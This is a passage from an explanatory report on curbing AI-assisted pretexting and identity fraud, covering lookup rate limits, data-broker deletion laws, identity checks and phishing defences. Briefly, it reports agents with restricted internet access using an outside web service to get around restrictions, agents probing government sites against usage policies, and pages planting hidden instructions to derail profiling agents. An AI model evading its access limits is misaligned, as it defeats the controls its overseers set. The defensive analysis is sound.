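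Hunt then blocked whole networks, certain software and briefly even countries. Each measure also shut out honest users, and abusers evaded the software blocks by changing the name their software gave. In 2019 he began requiring a key that cost $3.50 a month and applied the limit to the key. He expected abusers to be unwilling to identify themselves by paying with a credit card. His account is good evidence that limits on internet addresses failed, but it has no later figures on how much misuse the fee prevented.

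The limit hardly affected most honest users. Hunt found in *The Have I Been Pwned API Now Has Different Rate Limits* that ten requests a minute would be enough for well over 90% of subscribers. But some businesses had bought more than 100 keys, and a criminal with enough payment cards could do the same. At ten requests a minute, one $3.50 key would allow 432,000 searches in a 30-day month, or more than 1,200 for a cent. The fee mainly helps to identify customers, and the short answers do more than the fee to protect the people being searched for.

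A similar limit on a site with full profiles would most affect someone linking accounts in bulk, since Lermen and colleagues envisage searches over millions of candidates. At ten profiles a minute per account, collecting a million profiles would take 69 days with one account but only 17 hours with 100.

### Controls on looking up other people

People-search sites are harder to make safe, because their customers pay for exactly the details that Have I Been Pwned withholds. They could combine several controls:

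| Control | Main benefit | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Verify customers | Connects repeated misuse to one identity | They must hand over documents that could leak |
| Require a purpose | Gives investigators a false statement to pursue | More paperwork |
| Cap lookups of unrelated people | Slows research on many targets | Journalists and debt tracers need exemptions |
| Withhold home addresses and identity numbers | Denies callers useful security answers | Harder to find relatives or serve court papers |
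| Keep logs that an auditor can inspect | Helps to trace misuse afterwards | Creates a record of who investigated whom |

Hunt's figures are evidence about how much a cap burdens honest users. The case for the other controls rests on how they work, not on measured effects.

Requiring users to state a purpose is probably the weakest control by itself, since a fraudster can lie. Requiring proof of a relationship to the data is better. Have I Been Pwned, for example, shows sensitive breaches only to users who can open an email sent to the affected address. A people-search site could use a similar test for people checking their own entries, but someone looking for a lost cousin would have no such proof.

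A cap on lookups makes verification more useful. Suppose each customer may look up 20 unrelated people a month, and a false identity that passes verification costs $500 and lasts a month. Each dossier then costs an extra $25. At a 1% success rate, the payout a fraudster needs to break even rises from $1,600 to $4,100. The cap wouldn't stop a stalker with one target, and the site would have to recognise related people so that it didn't block someone building a family tree.

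A site that withholds a detail also needs to limit guessing. If it only confirms whether a birth date is right, someone who knows the year has at most 366 dates to try. At ten guesses a minute, they would find the right one in about 18 minutes on average. The site should therefore stop answering after a few wrong guesses about the same person, whichever account they come from.

Have I Been Pwned doesn't log searches, which protects people who check themselves but leaves no record of who searched for a victim. A people-search site has a stronger reason to keep logs because most of its customers are looking up somebody else. It could encrypt the logs and let an auditor open the relevant entries only after a complaint.

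### Rules for agents' connectors

The breach lookup service Have I Been Pwned lets agents connect through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to tools. According to its *MCP Server* page, an agent can read general information about breaches without signing in, but a user must sign in and approve access before the agent can search for an email address. The usual limits still apply. The terms also forbid bots from creating accounts, so a person is supposed to be responsible for each one.

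Some agent platforms and app stores ask developers to label each tool's risks. Have I Been Pwned labels its email search "read only" and not "destructive", the same labels it gives its tool for listing public breaches. It labels a tool that sends a verification email as destructive because a sent email can't be recalled. These labels describe side effects accurately, but they don't cover harm to the person being looked up. A platform that required approval only for destructive actions would let an agent look up any number of strangers without approval. Such a platform needs a separate label for tools that return information about people.

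An organisation can also restrict its own agents. Glama, a company that connects agents to tools, advertises in its *Have I Been Pwned* listing a way to switch off individual tools and log every call in full. This could help an employer catch an employee who misuses a company agent, but the listing is the vendor's own description, not a test. A criminal who runs their own agent can connect it to any tool without these controls.

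### Automated collection and agents that identify themselves

Social platforms often require visitors to log in, limit how many profiles an account can open, and challenge visitors that behave like bots. These measures slow bulk collection much more than research on one person, which may need only a few pages. Chen and colleagues' agent still found facts on LinkedIn, Twitter and Facebook, though the researchers didn't report how often platforms blocked it.

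Limits on outside programs also don't cover a platform's own AI features. Chen and colleagues reviewed ten major platforms with such features and found that half explicitly used people's published data for language-model inference. A platform could therefore block an outside agent while its own assistant summarised the same posts for anyone who asked.

Websites have traditionally managed automated visitors with a robots.txt file, which lists pages that programs should stay away from, and with the software name that each request can include. But a program can ignore the file or claim to be an ordinary browser. Recent evidence suggests that written rules alone don't stop agents. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu et al., 2026) reports signs that agents had probed government sites for public data, sometimes in violation of explicit usage policies. The researchers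 found no case in which the agents got non-public information.

Cryptographic signatures are harder to fake. The agent's operator signs each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature with the matching public key. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes giving each agent such an identity and letting it disclose only the attributes each situation requires. A website could then give known agents generous access and block one that misbehaved without blocking its whole network. But although a signature proves who controls the key, it doesn't show why the agent wants someone's address. A pretexter's agent can also leave requests unsigned and pose as a person's browser. To stop that, the website would have to restrict all unsigned visitors, including its human users.

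Page owners have tried to interfere with agents directly. Chen and colleagues tested pages containing either hidden instructions to abandon the task or planted false facts. Neither defence succeeded more than 0.23% of the time against their agent. They also propose that websites remove hidden data from files before publishing them. Seven of the 49 images their agent collected in one run still contained such data, in some cases including a location. The researchers didn't measure how much less an agent would learn about a person if this data were removed.

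### Where blocked searches go

An agent that meets a limit on one tool may switch to another. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu et al., 2026) presents evidence that agents with restricted internet access used an outside web service to get around the restrictions. People-search sites face the same problem. If four sites withhold a home address and a fifth sells it, an agent can still get it from the fifth, so a legal duty covering all five would protect the address much better than a voluntary rule at one.

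Even if every site had such a rule, an agent could still find an address in other ways, such as by inferring it, as Paleka and colleagues' agent did. But a limit has some value even when it pushes agents to other methods, because a longer search costs more to run and gives the agent more chances to pick the wrong person.

Controls on lawful services do not restrict criminal markets. Fast Company's *When passwords get stolen, this Australian guy alerts the world* contrasts Have I Been Pwned with sites that gave access to people's full exposed records. Sellers of such records have no reason to check whether a buyer intends harm. In its documentation, Have I Been Pwned tells would-be abusers that downloading the data dumps would be easier than querying the service one address at a time.

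Stricter controls on lawful search and lookup services could keep fraudsters from getting recent addresses and lists of relatives, which an old data dump may lack. They would do little to protect a birth date that has already leaked, because anyone with the leaked file can search it offline, without account checks, usage limits or audit logs.

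## Reducing what data brokers and breaches supply

A data broker can delete a record and stop selling it, but nobody can track down every copy of a file stolen in a breach. After a breach, a company can only reduce the amount of personal data that another one would expose.

### Why deleted records come back

A people-search record usually passes through several companies before anyone looks at it. County offices publish property deeds and court filings, and businesses sell phone listings, marketing lists and the names and addresses at the top of credit reports. Wholesale brokers buy this material, combine the records that seem to describe the same person and license the resulting profiles to people-search sites.

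The California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy) has described parts of this chain in its cases against brokers. LocateSmarter, an Iowa company, got some of its data through licensing agreements and made it available to its customers, according to CalPrivacy (2026). The data included birth dates, Social Security numbers, employment and driver's licence details, and sometimes a guess about whether a person was "litigious".

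SalesIntel, a Virginia broker, sells to marketers. CalPrivacy's *In the Matter of SalesIntel Research, Inc* (2026) describes a catalogue of more than 200 million professional contacts and 54 million mobile numbers. SalesIntel advertises that each contact includes the person's place in the company hierarchy, which would help a caller mention someone's manager. It also adds missing details to its clients' databases, so many clients may hold copies of a phone number that an opt-out at SalesIntel won't necessarily reach.

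A single opt-out seldom lasts because it removes a person's entry from a site, but the site keeps receiving data about them. The next delivery from a wholesaler may list the same person with a new address or a middle initial, and the site's software then creates a new entry. To prevent this, the site has to keep a short list of people it must not publish and check each delivery against it. If it deleted everything about someone, it could not recognise them later. SB 923, a California law signed in 2026, lets businesses keep the minimum data needed to make a deletion last (Frankfurt Kurnit, *California Legislation*, 2026).

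If 5% of deleted entries returned each month, 46% would be back after a year. Repeating the request every 45 days would keep that share to about 7% at most, provided each deletion took effect at once. Even then, the person's name may remain in the entries of parents or former flatmates.

### California's single deletion request

California's Delete Act of 2023 replaces hundreds of separate opt-outs with one standing request. Residents have been able to file it since January 2026 on the state's Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), and brokers had to start processing requests on 1 August. CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026) and CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) describe the process:

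1. A resident proves that they live in California and enters identifiers such as a name, email address and phone number. They can add their phone's advertising ID or their car's identification number.
2. The platform converts these to hashes, so it doesn't store the originals.
3. Each broker downloads the hashed requests and hashes its own records in the same way.
4. If the hashes match, the broker has 45 days to delete the person's data, unless an exemption applies.
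5. The broker reports the result, which the resident can look up.

Hash matching protects the people who make requests, but it can miss records. A broker that has only a person's old phone number can't match it to a hash of the new one. People who have moved or changed their name can improve their chances of a match by entering more identifiers.

Brokers must return to the platform at least every 45 days. According to *Deletion obligations under DROP are here!* (2026) by Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, which co-sponsored the law, a broker that acquires someone's data again must delete it again and may not sell new data about anyone who has made a request. AB 883 became law on 27 September, according to CalMatters' *AB 883* (2026). It shortens the interval to 30 days and gives brokers ten days to delete the data of elected officials and judges who ask.

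By early October, more than 550,000 Californians had signed up, or about 1.4% of the state's population. CalPrivacy reported that 99% of them had data deleted by at least one broker, and 70% by at least 100 brokers. It described these as results from the first three months, but published them only nine weeks after processing began.

One hundred brokers is about 15% of the more than 650 on the platform. Some of the others had no record of the person, and some had not finished. The figures also depend on brokers' own reports and don't separate people-search sites from advertising firms, whose data would be much less useful in a call to a bank. Independent audits don't begin until 2028.

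The main gap is data that the law exempts, including information from public records. A broker may refuse to delete an address that it took from a property deed, even though a stalker or an impostor would want it, so someone could still be easy to find after many successful deletions.

### Enforcement so far

A broker that fails to register owes $200 a day, or $73,000 a year. A broker that fails to delete data on request owes $200 a day for each request, so ignoring 1,000 requests would cost it $200,000 a day, more than the $116,490 that LocateSmarter paid in total.

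CalPrivacy has mostly pursued brokers that never registered. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse reports that four of them paid between about $35,000 and $56,600 each. A fifth, Background Alert, agreed to shut down through 2028 after advertising that it could find "scary" amounts of information about people. The most recent case in CalPrivacy's *Board decisions* dates from 27 August, before brokers' first deletion deadlines had passed, so these cases don't show how the agency will treat a registered broker that ignores deletion requests.

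Safar's *California DROP Is Now Enforceable* reports that about 30% of registered brokers had begun processing requests by CalPrivacy's August board meeting. The rest may still have been complying with the law, since they had 45 days to make their first visit to DROP. The industry asked CalPrivacy in a letter to limit enforcement during the first year, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Steps to Address California's Intricate DROP Mandates As Data Broker Cases Grow*.

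CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) warns that brokers have given the registry false information about what they collect and where they send it. They have to disclose, for example, whether they shared data with developers of generative AI. The fine for false information is $200 a day, whether or not the error was deliberate.

### Other state, federal and European laws

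No other state had a central deletion platform when DROP processing began, but several have registries or are creating them:

| State | Main requirements | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Texas and Oregon | Brokers register | In force |
| Vermont | Brokers register; new law adds deletion within 30 days of a request | Registry in force; key changes start in January 2027 |
| Connecticut | Brokers register and meet deletion duties | Registration starts in January 2027 |
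| New Jersey | Brokers register; nobody may sell sensitive data | Law in effect; first registrations expected from April to June 2027 |

*Data Brokers Face Rising Regulatory Pressure From States* describes the existing registries and Connecticut's new one, and Mondaq's *Vermont Just Changed the Rules for Data Brokers* covers Vermont's deletion rule. New Jersey's penalty of $50,000 for each sensitive record sold is much heavier than California's. But WilmerHale's *New Jersey Enacts Law Establishing Data Broker Registration Regime* (2026) quotes an official who told reporters that the state would not enforce the law until legislators fixed its defects. The law counts categories such as health and precise location as sensitive data, but not an ordinary home address or birth date.

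A broker can also ignore a registry. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Privacy Rights Clearinghouse compared the four existing state registries and found hundreds of brokers that had registered in one state but not another, according to The Verge Today's *Eff privacy advocates state investigate data brokers*. California's registry lacked 291 of them and Texas's lacked 524. States define brokers differently, which could explain some of the gaps, but the comparison can't detect brokers that registered nowhere.

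Federal law is stricter about lying to get data than about selling it. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 makes it a crime to get a customer's financial information by deceiving either the bank or the customer. It also prohibits asking someone else to get the information while knowing that they will use deception. The Telephone Records and Privacy Protection Act of 2006 does much the same for phone records, with a sentence of up to ten years. Both laws apply whether or not the caller used an agent for background research. Neither would cover a lie told to learn where someone works, as in the Docusearch case, though other laws might.

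In December 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to bring more data brokers under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which lets companies sell credit reports only for approved purposes such as lending and tenant screening. The rule would have covered the names, addresses, birth dates and Social Security numbers that credit bureaus hold, an important source for people-search sites. The bureau withdrew the proposal in May 2025. California's governor vetoed AB 1542, a 2026 bill that would have banned businesses from selling sensitive personal information to third parties.

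European law puts more of the burden on the company. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a broker needs a legal basis for holding someone's data and must generally tell that person within a month of getting it from another source. People can ask for erasure in certain circumstances, and they can object to the use of their data. If they object, the company must stop using the data for direct marketing, but it can continue other uses if it shows compelling reasons. A company that erases data must normally inform those it passed the data to, which partly addresses the resale problem. But Europeans still have to find each broker and write to it, and the right to erasure has exceptions for freedom of expression and legal claims.

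### How well removal works

Before DROP, people who wanted their information removed from people-search sites could opt out by hand or pay a service to do it. Consumer Reports compared the two methods in *Data Defense* (2024), using 32 volunteers and 13 sites. It signed up 28 volunteers for seven removal services, four per service, and opted the other four out by hand.

The 28 people began with 332 listings, about 12 per person. After four months, the services had removed 117 (35%). The two best services, Optery and EasyOptOuts, removed 68% and 65%, while the two worst removed 6%. Opting out by hand removed 70%. With four people per service, the small differences among the top results mean little, but the gap between the best and worst services is too large to dismiss.

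Every volunteer still appeared on at least one site. This is unsurprising, because even if each removal independently has a 70% chance of success, someone with 12 listings has only about a 1% chance of removing them all. A pretexter may need only one listing, but partial removal can still help if the remaining listing is out of date or if the attacker can no longer check it against another.

Brokers have made access and opt-out requests harder than necessary. In *Consumer Beware!* (2025), van Kempen and colleagues asked all 543 brokers then on California's registry for access to the data they held. More than 40% never replied, and some that replied asked for personal details they had not previously collected. LocateSmarter required the last four digits of a Social Security number from people who wanted to opt out, which CalPrivacy found unlawful. Companies still use those digits to check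 identity, so people had to give the broker one more fact that an impostor could use.

Reporters found another 35 brokers whose deletion pages contained code that kept the pages out of Google's results (Jackson, 2026, *California's Privacy Delete Button*). With a central platform, residents don't have to find each broker's page or send the broker more information than it already has.

No published trial appears to have measured whether removal lowers fraud or harassment. People who sign up for DROP probably differ from those who don't, since some sign up because a stalker or fraudster has already found them. Simply comparing the two groups could therefore make deletion look useless or harmful.

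California could get better evidence by inviting randomly chosen residents to use DROP and comparing their fraud reports with everyone else's. The trial would have to be large. Suppose 1% of people suffer this kind of fraud each year and deletion cuts their risk by a fifth. If everyone invited signed up and nobody else did, the trial would need about 35,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If the invitation raised sign-ups by only 20 percentage points, the trial would need nearly a million per group.

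A cheaper study could run a profiling agent on the same volunteers before and after deletion. Paleka and colleagues' agent searched public registers as well as commercial databases, so it might recover many of the deleted facts at a slightly higher cost. Researchers could record which facts disappeared, which cost more to find and which the agent now got wrong. Deletion would probably protect unlisted phone numbers and past addresses most, and facts that relatives or employers publish least.

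### Public records and free speech

Journalists use public records and people-search sites to confirm a source's identity, lawyers use them to find witnesses and deliver court papers, and landlords use them to check applicants. A broad right to have this information deleted could help a victim hide their address, but it could also help a dishonest contractor hide past lawsuits.

DROP avoids much of this conflict because it doesn't remove anything from courthouses or property registers. The Delete Act also exempts data that the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act already regulates, and that law covers companies that screen tenants. A landlord can still order a screening report, and applicants have a right to dispute mistakes in it. Journalists and process servers are harder cases because they rely on brokers when checking every county's records would take too long. Limiting access to verified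 users could preserve some of that work without letting anyone with a payment card buy the same file.

Some exemptions that protect legitimate searches also protect the pretexter's sources. The problem grows as agents get better at reading public registers themselves. Once an agent can search hundreds of county websites with little effort, deleting a broker's compilation no longer makes the information much harder to find. Governments could leave home addresses out of the online copies of records that don't need them, while keeping the full records available at the office.

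The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, is a separate obstacle to laws that stop private companies from publishing addresses. New Jersey passed Daniel's Law in 2020 after a disgruntled lawyer killed a federal judge's son at the judge's home. The lawyer had found the address on people-search sites, according to Smalley (2026) in *Court strikes down West Virginia law*. Daniel's Law gives judges, police officers and certain other people the right to request that websites stop disclosing their home addresses and unpublished phone numbers.

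Officials are still at risk from people who look up their addresses. In its analysis of AB 883, California's Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee cites the person indicted for the 2025 murders of a Minnesota legislator and her husband, who allegedly had a list of more than 45 officials' addresses from people-search sites. A law that protects only officials leaves out most people whom a stalker or fraudster might target, but legislators can more easily show why it is needed.

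Brokers have challenged New Jersey's law, and its future depends partly on what a plaintiff must prove. In 2024 a federal district judge upheld it but thought it would probably be unconstitutional if it made companies liable without fault, according to Klein Moynihan Turco, a law firm that advises marketing companies. In August 2026 the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled that people seeking compensation for actual losses don't have to prove anything about the company's state of mind, according to Clark Hill's *New Jersey Supreme Court Holds Daniel's Law Contains No Mens Rea Requirement* (2026). The case then returned to the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, for a decision on whether the law is constitutional.

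Courts have reasoned differently about Daniel's Law, so it is uncertain whether the law will survive. Experts interviewed for Law360's *NJ Justices Signaled Likely End To Daniel's Law, Experts Say* thought the state ruling would probably end it. But another federal district ruling rejected a First Amendment challenge in April, according to the winning side's lawyers, Porzio, Bromberg & Newman (2026). The Third Circuit has let the parties continue gathering evidence while it considers the appeal, and the litigation was still going on in late October.

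On 27 October a different federal appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, struck down West Virginia's version, holding that it restricted speech because of its subject and made brokers liable in too many circumstances. West Virginia allowed officials to sue a company without first asking it to remove their data, so the ruling is a poor guide to laws that require such a request. It could still encourage challenges to them.

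Supporters of deletion can't rely on the Supreme Court's 1989 decision about practical obscurity to settle these cases, because it let the FBI keep its own compilation private, while Daniel's Law stops companies from publishing information they already have. A law has a better chance in court if it requires notice, gives companies time to comply and makes exceptions for reporting on matters of public concern. Each of these conditions also gives brokers more time or more grounds to keep an address online.

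### Leaving less for the next breach

Deletion at a broker can also keep someone out of a future breach dump. A breach at National Public Data, a Florida background-check company, exposed a database with hundreds of millions of Social Security numbers and became widely known in 2024. Most of the people in the database had never dealt with the company. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Florida Data Broker Fined $46,000 by California Privacy Watchdog* (2025) reported that California later fined the company for failing to register as a broker, rather than for the breach. The fine equals 230 days at the standard rate of $200 a day and is tiny compared with the harm such a file could do.

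Companies that deal with people directly can reduce the damage by collecting less data, which helps most with facts that never change. For example, a shop that never asks for a birth date can't leak one. The GDPR requires companies to limit personal data to what they need for their purpose, and California law has a similar rule, which CalPrivacy applied to LocateSmarter's opt-out form.

Keeping data for less time also reduces how much a breach exposes. Suppose a company gains 100,000 customers a year and each stays for only a few months. A thief could take a million customers' records if the company keeps them for ten years, but only 200,000 if it deletes them after two. The reduction is smaller for a company whose customers stay for decades, and the law requires banks and cryptocurrency exchanges to keep some identity records.

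Such companies can still restrict what their staff see, including support agents like the ones criminals bribed in the Coinbase case. A support agent handling a login problem may need to confirm a phone number, but probably doesn't need to see an account balance or a passport image. A system could show those details only for an open support request and flag staff who look up unusually many customers. These controls would have made the stolen data less useful for choosing victims, even if the criminals had bribed the same people.

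Once data has leaked, a quick notice can make victims wary of callers who know it. The notice should therefore list which facts leaked and explain how to contact the company independently. A vague notice may even help an impostor, who can phone customers and offer to protect them from the breach.

Some evidence suggests that breach notification laws reduce fraud. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared US states before and after they adopted such laws, and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by an average of 6.1%. The study covers identity theft in general and long predates language model agents, so it doesn't show how much a notice protects someone from a well-researched phone call. The laws may also have worked partly by pushing companies to improve their security.

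The legal deadline for reporting a breach usually starts when the company discovers it, not when it happens. Since January 2026, California has required companies to notify residents within 30 days of discovery, with some exceptions. The GDPR gives companies 72 hours to report a breach to the regulator, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, they must also tell the people affected without undue delay. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the 72 hours to 96 and dropping the duty to report lower-risk breaches to regulators.

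When a breach goes unnoticed for months, faster detection helps customers more than faster notices. Coinbase's breach went undiscovered for 136 days, during which no notification deadline had begun. Cutting a 30-day notice period to three days would have given customers 27 more days of warning, whereas discovering the theft within a month would have given them more than 100.

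## Identity checks that leaked data cannot pass

An organisation can make leaked facts useless to impostors by no longer accepting them as proof of identity. This works whether the impostor got the facts from a language model agent, a bribed employee or a text search of a stolen file.

A better identity check can greatly raise the attacker's costs. In the earlier example, the bank accepted the caller's answers 20% of the time, and 1.6% of all attempts succeeded. At $16 per dossier, the attacker needed an average of $1,000 from each success to break even. If a better check cut the bank's acceptance rate to 1%, only 0.08% of attempts would succeed, and the attacker would need $20,000 from each.

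### Why facts no longer prove identity

In knowledge-based authentication, an organisation asks a question that the customer chose in advance, such as the name of a first pet, or one drawn from records such as a credit file. GAO's *Data Protection* (2019), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, describes how federal agencies relied on credit bureaus to question people who applied for benefits online. The agencies assumed that only the real person would know the answers. The data that thieves stole in 2017 from Equifax, one of those bureaus, could help an impostor answer such questions. NIST's David Temoshok told PYMNTS that breaches had made this kind of information "pretty much publicly available".

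Security questions also keep out genuine customers. *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery* (Bonneau, Caron and colleagues, 2015) studied millions of attempts to recover Google accounts and found that 40% of English-speaking US users could not recall their answers. Codes sent by text message worked over 80% of the time. If 60% of genuine customers can answer a question and a leak lets 80% of impostors answer it, a correct answer is weak evidence that the caller is an impostor.

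The current edition of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4, 2025) bars organisations from verifying identity by asking questions about personal details. They can still ask for a name and birth date to find the right record, but they need other evidence that the applicant is the person it describes. For example, the applicant can return a code sent to a confirmed address, sign in to an existing bank account or match the photograph on an identity document.

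NIST still allows the questions as an extra fraud check, presumably because a wrong answer can be a useful warning even though a right one proves little. It also requires identity services to keep failed applicants from learning which of their details were correct. A help desk could adopt the same rule against callers like Scattered Spider's, who use early calls to find out what information they still need.

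The guidelines are mandatory for US federal agencies but not for most private companies, and even the agencies were slow to change. NIST effectively prohibited the questions for sensitive uses in 2017, but only two of the six agencies that GAO reviewed had dropped them by 2019. Officials blamed high costs and the difficulty of serving people without mobile phones. GAO now lists all its recommendations as implemented, although some agencies had only produced a plan to stop using the questions.

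### A help-desk reset, handled two ways

In a fictional case, a caller tells a company's IT help desk that she is Nadia Brooks from the accounts department. She says she has lost her phone and asks for a new password and for her login codes to be sent to a new number. The caller has a stolen personnel file with Brooks's birth date, manager's name and employee number.

A fact-based procedure fails at the first step:

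1. The help-desk agent asks for the three facts, and the caller gets them all right.
2. The agent resets the password.
3. The agent registers the new phone number, so the caller receives every future login code.

Anyone who has a leaked file with all three answers can pass the identity check, even if the agent asking the questions follows every rule. Three questions are much safer than one only if a stranger who knows one answer is no more likely to know the others. In that case, if 1% of strangers could answer each question, only one in a million could answer all three.

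A call-back procedure uses the same facts only to find the record:

1. The agent looks up Brooks by her employee number.
2. The agent ends the call and rings the number already on file, not the one the caller gave.
3. Brooks answers and says she didn't ask for a reset.
4. The agent refuses the request and warns the security team.

If Brooks really had lost her phone, nobody would answer. The agent must not then fall back on the three questions, or impostors will claim to have lost their phones. Brooks could instead show her identity card at the office, or her manager could confirm in person that the request is hers.

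Checking a document by video is easier but less reliable. NIST lets automated checks accept up to 10% of forged documents, and warns that every kind of remote identity check is vulnerable in some way to fake images or video.

The sign-in volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) describes other ways to recover a typical account protected by two factors. The user can supply two recovery codes obtained by different methods, combine one code with a sign-in method that still works, or repeat the original identity check. A company could give Brooks a printed code when she joins, to use if she loses her phone.

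### What a call-back can miss

Call-backs also protect people who receive requests. An employee who gets new bank details from a supplier can call the number on an old invoice, and a customer who gets a call from someone claiming to be their bank can hang up and call the number on their card. This stops a pretexter who knows a lot about someone but doesn't control the number being called.

Calling back the number on file doesn't stop a pretexter who has persuaded the mobile operator to move the victim's number to another SIM card. NIST therefore restricts sending login codes by phone call or text message, and advises organisations to check for recent SIM changes or number transfers before sending one. A pretexter could also get the number on file changed before asking for the reset. NIST treats a new number as a new way to sign in, so the account holder has to authenticate before adding it.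 A cautious help desk would also keep using the old number for callbacks for a few days after any change.

A help desk still needs to call back even if its staff recognise the caller's voice. NIST bars automated voice comparison as a way to sign in, and the staff member who answers may never have spoken to the employee before.

### Sign-in keys tied to the genuine site

A security key or passkey lets people sign in without typing a secret that a fake site could capture. It works as follows:

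1. When someone registers, their device creates a pair of linked keys for that website's address. The site gets the public key, and the private key stays under the user's control.
2. At each sign-in, the site sends a new random number.
3. The browser tells the device which address is asking, and the device signs the number with the private key for that address.
4. The site checks the signature with the public key.

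A copy of the site at another address can't get a usable signature, even if the message that brought the victim there was convincing. NIST calls this phishing resistance, meaning that the protection works "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant". A six-digit code isn't phishing-resistant, because a fake site can pass it on to the real one before it expires.

These keys would prevent most of the clicks in the phishing trials from leading to a stolen login, provided the site doesn't also accept a password alone. They don't protect someone whose device has malware that steals login cookies, or Brooks if the help desk registers a new key for an impostor. NIST calls the replacement of lost sign-in methods the weak point of many systems.

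### Second approvers and waiting periods

A second approver can stop a payment or an account reset when a pretext has fooled one employee. Suppose each of two employees approves 10% of fraudulent requests. If they decide independently, only 1% get through. But if the second approves 90% of the fraudulent requests that the first approved, 9% get through, which is barely better than having one approver. The second person should contact the requester separately instead of rereading the same email. Requiring two approvers also makes it harder for criminals to get a reset by bribing one support agent, but it doesn't help a customer who controls their own account and has nobody to consult.

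Waiting periods work best when the account holder is also warned. NIST requires organisations to notify the account holder after every account recovery, with clear instructions for disputing it. Without a delay, the notice may arrive after the thief has emptied the account. If the organisation also blocks withdrawals for 24 hours, and 70% of account holders would see the notice in that time, the delay could stop up to 70% of the takeovers that passed the earlier checks. It would not help people whose phone and email the attacker already controls.

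None of these checks on account access would have stopped the Coinbase customers from moving their own money, because the real customers would have passed them. Calling the company's published number would have exposed the impostor, but a customer who believes the story has no reason to call. A delay on the first payment to a new recipient gives victims time to talk to someone and makes urgent stories less effective. The delay is much weaker against a pretexter who has spent weeks gaining the victim's trust, and it inconveniences anyone making a legitimate urgent payment to a new recipient.

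### How much staff training helps

Employers often rely on training to help staff recognise a false story. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports on an eight-month trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. The hospital system sent everyone simulated phishing about once a month, using ten different emails in all. It randomly assigned staff to five groups. People in four groups saw a training page if they clicked a link, while those in the fifth saw only an error page.

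On average across the ten emails, 13.76% of the untrained group and 12.04% of the trained groups clicked. After adjusting for differences such as which email people received, Ho and colleagues estimated that training reduced the odds of clicking by 9.5%. If 20 employees received an email and each decided independently whether to click, that difference in click rates would only lower the chance of at least one click from 95% to 92%.

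The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about an Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about holiday policy. Over the eight months, 56% of staff clicked at least once. Ho and colleagues found no significant link between how recently people had completed their compulsory annual training and how likely they were to click.

The effect was small partly because people saw the training only after clicking, so in any month most people in the trained groups learned nothing new. Those who did see it rarely paid attention. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of them. People who completed an interactive session later had 19% lower odds of clicking than others assigned the same kind of training. But they chose to finish it, so they may have been more careful to begin with.

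Ho and colleagues point out that most earlier studies found that training helped people avoid phishing, but many took place in laboratories or lacked a randomly chosen untrained group. Controlled trials in real workplaces have been less encouraging. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that training people after they clicked did not help and could make them more susceptible. A follow-up study, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), suggested that the training may cause overconfidence. According to Ho and colleagues, the follow-up did find a small improvement, but emails that only warned of consequences for future failures worked just as well.

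Some people also click on phishing emails more often than others. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns at a US university. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. The study estimated that clicking and seeing the training page accounted for 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points of this gap, and it attributed most repeat clicking to lasting differences between people. This suggests that some staff need technical protection more than another lesson. Training pages that used emotional framing or explicitly encouraged people to report phishing largely removed the effect of an earlier click.

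Personalised lessons might do better, but *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (2026) tested them on 51 students with a multiple-choice quiz after 30 minutes of learning. A quiz can't measure whether people will notice a false story at work months later.

Encouraging people to report phishing seems more useful than training them never to click. Lain and colleagues found that employees' reports quickly exposed new phishing campaigns, that the workload was acceptable and that people kept reporting over long periods. A single report can protect everyone who hasn't opened the email yet, but it helps less when a pretexter contacts only one person. All these studies dealt with email, so they are weak evidence about training for phone calls, where staff could practise a definite rule such as calling back.

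### Filters for personalised phishing

Ordinary filters look for suspicious wording, links or senders, and a well-written personal email may have none of these. *PiMRef* (Liu, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that instead checks the sender's claimed identity. It finds which organisation the sender claims to represent, looks up that organisation's official email domains and compares them with the sender's address. If they don't match and the email asks the recipient to do something, the filter raises an alarm.

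Liu and colleagues tested the filter on 14,672 emails that language models had written for 681 people with public profiles. It caught 86.4% of them and wrongly flagged 0.81% of legitimate emails. If the 13.6% it missed were as persuasive as the emails in Czybik and colleagues' university trial, 1,000 phishing emails would get about 14 clicks instead of 104.

Even a low rate of false alarms causes trouble at a large organisation. *HealthTech's Out Phishing* (2025) reported that UC San Diego Health receives about 30 million emails a month and blocks half of them, and estimated that about 15,000 malicious emails could still get through. At the rates Liu and colleagues measured, their filter would catch about 13,000 of these but also flag about 121,000 legitimate emails, so only one alarm in ten would be correct. In a test on 12,289 real emails, about 90% of the filter's alarms were correct,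 but that collection included spam feeds and emails from traps set for phishers, so it contained far more phishing than a normal inbox. Because most flagged emails in a normal inbox would be legitimate, adding a warning to them would be safer than deleting them automatically.

The filter can't check phone calls, and it is not designed to catch messages from a colleague's hijacked account, which come from the correct domain. It would probably also miss messages from an invented organisation that uses its own domain, since there is no genuine address to compare them with.

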